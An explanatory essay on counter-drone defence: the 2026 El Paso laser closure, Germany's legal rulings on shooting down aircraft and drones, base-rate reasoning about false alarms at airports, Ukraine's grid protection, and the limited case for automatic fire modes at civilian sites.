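On 9 February 2026, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, fired a counter-drone laser from Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso, a Texan city of nearly 700,000 people. This led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, to close the airspace over the city that month.

The Pentagon had allowed CBP to use the weapon, a 20-kilowatt laser. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion piece that cites the Wall Street Journal, says Hegseth had approved the loan the month before. The Pentagon and the FAA were due to discuss the laser later in February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (2026). The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* reports that officials had told the FAA about a ten-day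 period in which they would use the laser, but not about the shot.

On the evening of 10 February, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, ordered the airspace within 10 nautical miles of the airport, up to about 18,000 feet, closed for ten days. The FAA reopened it within hours, but by then airlines had cancelled 14 flights and medical flights had diverted to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

The target was probably a party balloon, although the administration said publicly that a Mexican cartel's drone had entered US airspace. An unnamed US official told NPR that CBP had shot down what now appeared to be a metallic balloon (Michigan Public, *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026). Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after drone suspicion* also cites an official who confirmed a balloon. Funk and Toropin, of the Associated Press,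 report instead that the laser hit nothing. In June, a New Mexico congressman was still trying to get an official report on the closure (Lopez, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*, 2026).

On 26 February, the military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to CBP near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. Public accounts of both incidents describe people deciding to fire, so the incidents are evidence of how badly people can identify small objects, not of a fault in an automatic mode. Both also happened at sites where the operators expected to see cartel drones.

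The Pentagon and the FAA disagreed about the law. A Pentagon nominee told senators that section 130i did not require the FAA's approval and that 14 months of coordination had taken place, according to a letter from Sen. Tammy Duckworth's office (2026). The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data needed for a safety assessment. Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, asked three inspectors general to investigate. The nominee has a point about approval, because section 130i requires the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA on anything that might affect aviation safety but does not give the FAA a veto. The FAA can still close the airspace, as it did over El Paso.

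Ding (2026), in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*, reported a new agreement on joint tests in March. On 10 April, the FAA announced that the laser did not increase the risk to passenger aircraft if operators used proper safety controls, according to EIN Presswire's *FAA and DOW Sign Landmark Safety Agreement to Protect Southern Border* (2026). On 9 November, five departments signed a broader agreement under which the FAA will assess proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks the precautions are inadequate. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) notes that the departments did not publish the text. An FAA representative told Reuters that the agency had already approved more than 1,000 coordination requests and could handle some within 24 hours.

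These measures deal with the danger a beam poses to passing aircraft. They should make a surprise closure less likely, but they don't prevent an operator from mistaking a balloon for a drone.

### Germany's court ruling and its new law

In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to order the military to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, because doing so treats the passengers as mere objects and violates their human dignity. This argument did not apply to an aircraft that was empty or carried only attackers. The court also found that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in that role. In 2012, the full court relaxed this restriction and accepted the use of military weapons inside Germany in exceptional catastrophes.

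The ruling therefore does not prevent a state from shooting down drones, but it makes the cost rule for setting thresholds hard to defend if the target might be an airliner. The court was considering deliberate shots at a known airliner, so the ruling does not directly settle whether a state may accept a small chance of firing on one by mistake. It does suggest that a German government could not defend an automatic mode simply by calculating that it would save more people than it killed.

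Until 2026, the main legal obstacle in Germany was the limit on who could act against drones. The military could already use force against drones over its own sites, according to a 2025 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. But when it helped state police elsewhere, it could not use weapons or other means to stop a drone, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026). The government argued that the police lacked the equipment to stop every type of drone. In the draft law sent to the Bundesrat, the upper house, it said that drones appeared in German airspace almost daily and that foreign states were presumably behind some of them (*Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2025).

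Germany's parliament voted on 26 February 2026 to let the military intercept or shoot down drones when it assists the federal states, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). Experts suspect Russia of many of the flights. But *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, in junge Welt, a left-wing daily that opposes the law, says that nobody has traced any alleged sighting to a foreign state. Both claims can be true because investigators often cannot find the pilot.

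Germans still disagree about who should protect which sites. Members of parliament have asked the government to let infrastructure operators act for themselves, according to Table.Media's *German Bundestag wants to involve critical infrastructure operators more closely* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) argues that the military should handle surveillance drones over its own sites and leave civilian sites to the state police.

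### War and peace, factor by factor

| Factor | Air defence in war | Civilian site in peacetime | Does military experience transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hostile objects | High in a raid, low between raids | Very low almost all the time | Only from the quiet periods of a war |
| Cost of a wrongful engagement | Usually a friendly aircraft and its crew | Usually somebody's camera drone; at worst an airliner | Partly; the worst case is the same |
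| Cost of a leaker | Often deaths or a lost ship | Usually a delay or some photographs; occasionally an explosion | No; military settings would fire too readily |
| Intervention time | Seconds to minutes | Often minutes, but less for a drone launched nearby | The way of calculating it does; the figures do not |
| Cooperative identification | Encrypted IFF | Transponders on airliners; identity broadcasts from many drones | Partly; silence is weak evidence in both |
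| People below | Troops, open sea, or residents who may have had a warning | Passengers, workers and residents with no warning | Lessons about debris do; the willingness to accept it does not |
| Legal authority | The law of armed conflict and military orders | Specific powers for named agencies | Very little |

How long an operator has to intervene depends heavily on how far away the defenders first detect the drone. A small drone flying at 15 metres a second takes 200 seconds to cover 3 kilometres, enough for one operator to make 13 judgements of 15 seconds each. The arms company BAE Systems claims in a brochure, quoted by The Cipher Brief, that engagements "frequently occur in seconds". BAE sells counter-drone weapons, but the claim is plausible if buildings or trees hide the drone until it is close. If the drone is first detected at 300 metres, the operator has 20 seconds. A civilian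 site can often gain more time by adding sensors than by letting the computer fire.

Remote ID is a partial equivalent of IFF for drones. The United States and the European Union require many drones to use it to broadcast their identity and position. The broadcast often includes the pilot's location too, but it doesn't show what the pilot intends. An attacker can switch it off or copy another drone's, and some light hobby drones are exempt. But police can use it to find a pilot and ask them to land, which a missile crew can't do.

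The possible consequences of a mistake are also more extreme than in most military cases. A wrong shot usually destroys a drone worth perhaps a thousand dollars, but near a runway it could hit an aircraft with 200 people on board. People made the decisions that destroyed several airliners, so keeping a person in charge does not remove that danger.

### An airport with one hostile drone a year

Suppose an airport's sensors track 100,000 birds, balloons and other small objects in a year, 300 drones flown by careless or ignorant people, and one hostile drone. The software labels 99 per cent of drones correctly and mistakes one in 1,000 of the other objects for a drone. These figures are illustrative, and software this accurate would be very good by any ordinary standard.

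| Object | Tracks in a year | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, balloons and other objects | 100,000 | 100 |
| Drones flown by careless or ignorant people | 300 | 297 |
| Hostile drones | 1 | 0.99 |
| Total | 100,301 | About 398 |

By Bayes' rule, only about one alarm in 400 is caused by a hostile drone. Better classification would not help much, because software cannot detect a pilot's intent. Even if it never misclassified a bird as a drone, it would raise about 300 alarms for harmless drones for every one caused by a hostile drone.

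The airport could add a second test, such as whether the object flies straight towards a terminal without broadcasting an identity. If 90 per cent of hostile drones meet this test and 2 per cent of the other objects that raised alarms do, about nine alarms a year remain, and one in ten of them is hostile. By the cost rule, a 10 per cent chance justifies a response only if a mistaken one does less than about a ninth of the harm a hostile drone would do. Sending a patrol or delaying a departure easily meets that standard, but firing a gun across the approach to a runway almost certainly does not.

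Even mild responses become disruptive if most alarms are false. Stopping flights for 15 minutes at each of 398 alarms would close the airport for about 100 hours a year. The second test would reduce this to a little over two hours, but the airport would then miss about one in ten of the hostile drones that the first test had caught.

If 50 hostile drones attacked on a single night, however, the same software would raise about 50 correct alarms and only one false alarm. About 98 per cent of the alarms would then be correct, with no improvement in the sensors. The difficulty in using an automatic mode is establishing that such an attack is under way.

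### Ukraine's power grid

Ukraine comes much closer to those conditions than any airport in peacetime. Russia has attacked its power stations and substations since October 2022, and when a strike gets through in winter, thousands of homes can lose heating and light. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights on the first day of the full-scale invasion, so its air defence crews don't have to distinguish attack drones from airliners. They still have to avoid hitting their own aircraft and a growing number of their interceptor drones.

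Ukraine defends its power grid in layers. Thousands of microphones on poles pick up the engine noise of approaching drones, and software combines the detections into tracks. Ukraine then tries to stop the drones with machine-gun crews on trucks, jammers, interceptor drones and missiles. For the most part, detection is automatic and humans decide whether to fire, even though nearly everything that flies towards a substation at night is hostile.

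Air raid sirens also send people to shelters, where they are safer from both the drone and the debris of an interception. A city in peacetime has no such routine, so a low-altitude explosion like the one in Bahrain could hurt more people.

Some of the protective measures that transfer best to civilian use involve no shooting. Ukraine has surrounded important transformers with wire baskets of stone and built concrete shelters over others. These barriers cannot stop every missile, but they reduce the damage from drones without any risk of shooting down an airliner by mistake. A power company could build them in peacetime without special powers over the airspace.

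### The case for a closed zone, and the case against

Automatic force is easiest to justify at a remote power plant during a mass attack. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents launched more than 100 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. If 30 drones took off 2 kilometres from a plant and flew at 20 metres a second, they would arrive in 100 seconds. One operator could judge six of them in that time, so judging all 30 would take five operators already at their screens. Very few civilian sites could afford to keep that many on constant watch.

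Before any attack, the plant's owner and the authorities could reduce the risk of a wrongful engagement by permanently closing the airspace around the plant, fencing off the ground below and choosing a short-range weapon. In October 2026, the FAA banned unauthorised drones from a strip one nautical mile wide along the whole Mexican border, so closing a small circle over a plant is feasible. The automatic mode could stay locked until the sensors tracked at least ten drones approaching together and a supervisor turned a key. This would exclude lone hobbyists, who cause most of the alarms in the airport example. With these limits, no other aircraft should be within range, so refusing to automate could mean losing the plant without making any aircraft safer.

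The first argument against the mode is that it would rarely be useful. A plant might wait 20 years for a mass attack. During that time, the software would age, the supervisors would get no real practice, and engineers would have little evidence of how the system behaved with ten or more real targets. The supervisor would still have to recognise the attack and turn the key within 100 seconds. If the owner left the mode unlocked to save those seconds, it would be active whenever geese, balloons or rescue helicopters came near during those 20 years.

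An attacker could also trigger the automatic mode on purpose. Ten cheap balloons released upwind might meet the condition for a mass attack and cause the guns to use up their ammunition and scatter debris before the real drones arrived. The El Paso closure shows how much disruption can follow one shot at what was probably a single balloon, even when people make the decisions.

The case for automatic force is strong only when four conditions hold together: the zone is empty, there is clear evidence of a mass attack, the automatic mode is active only briefly, and the weapon can't reach far beyond the fence. An urban airport can't meet the first condition while it is open. A remote plant could meet all four, but in the United States its owner has no legal power to fire, and local police must judge each drone individually. Congress would have to change the requirement for individual judgment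 before police could use an automatic mode there. In the meantime, extra sensors, trained operators and concrete around the transformers would improve the plant's defences, and would be useful even if no attack came.
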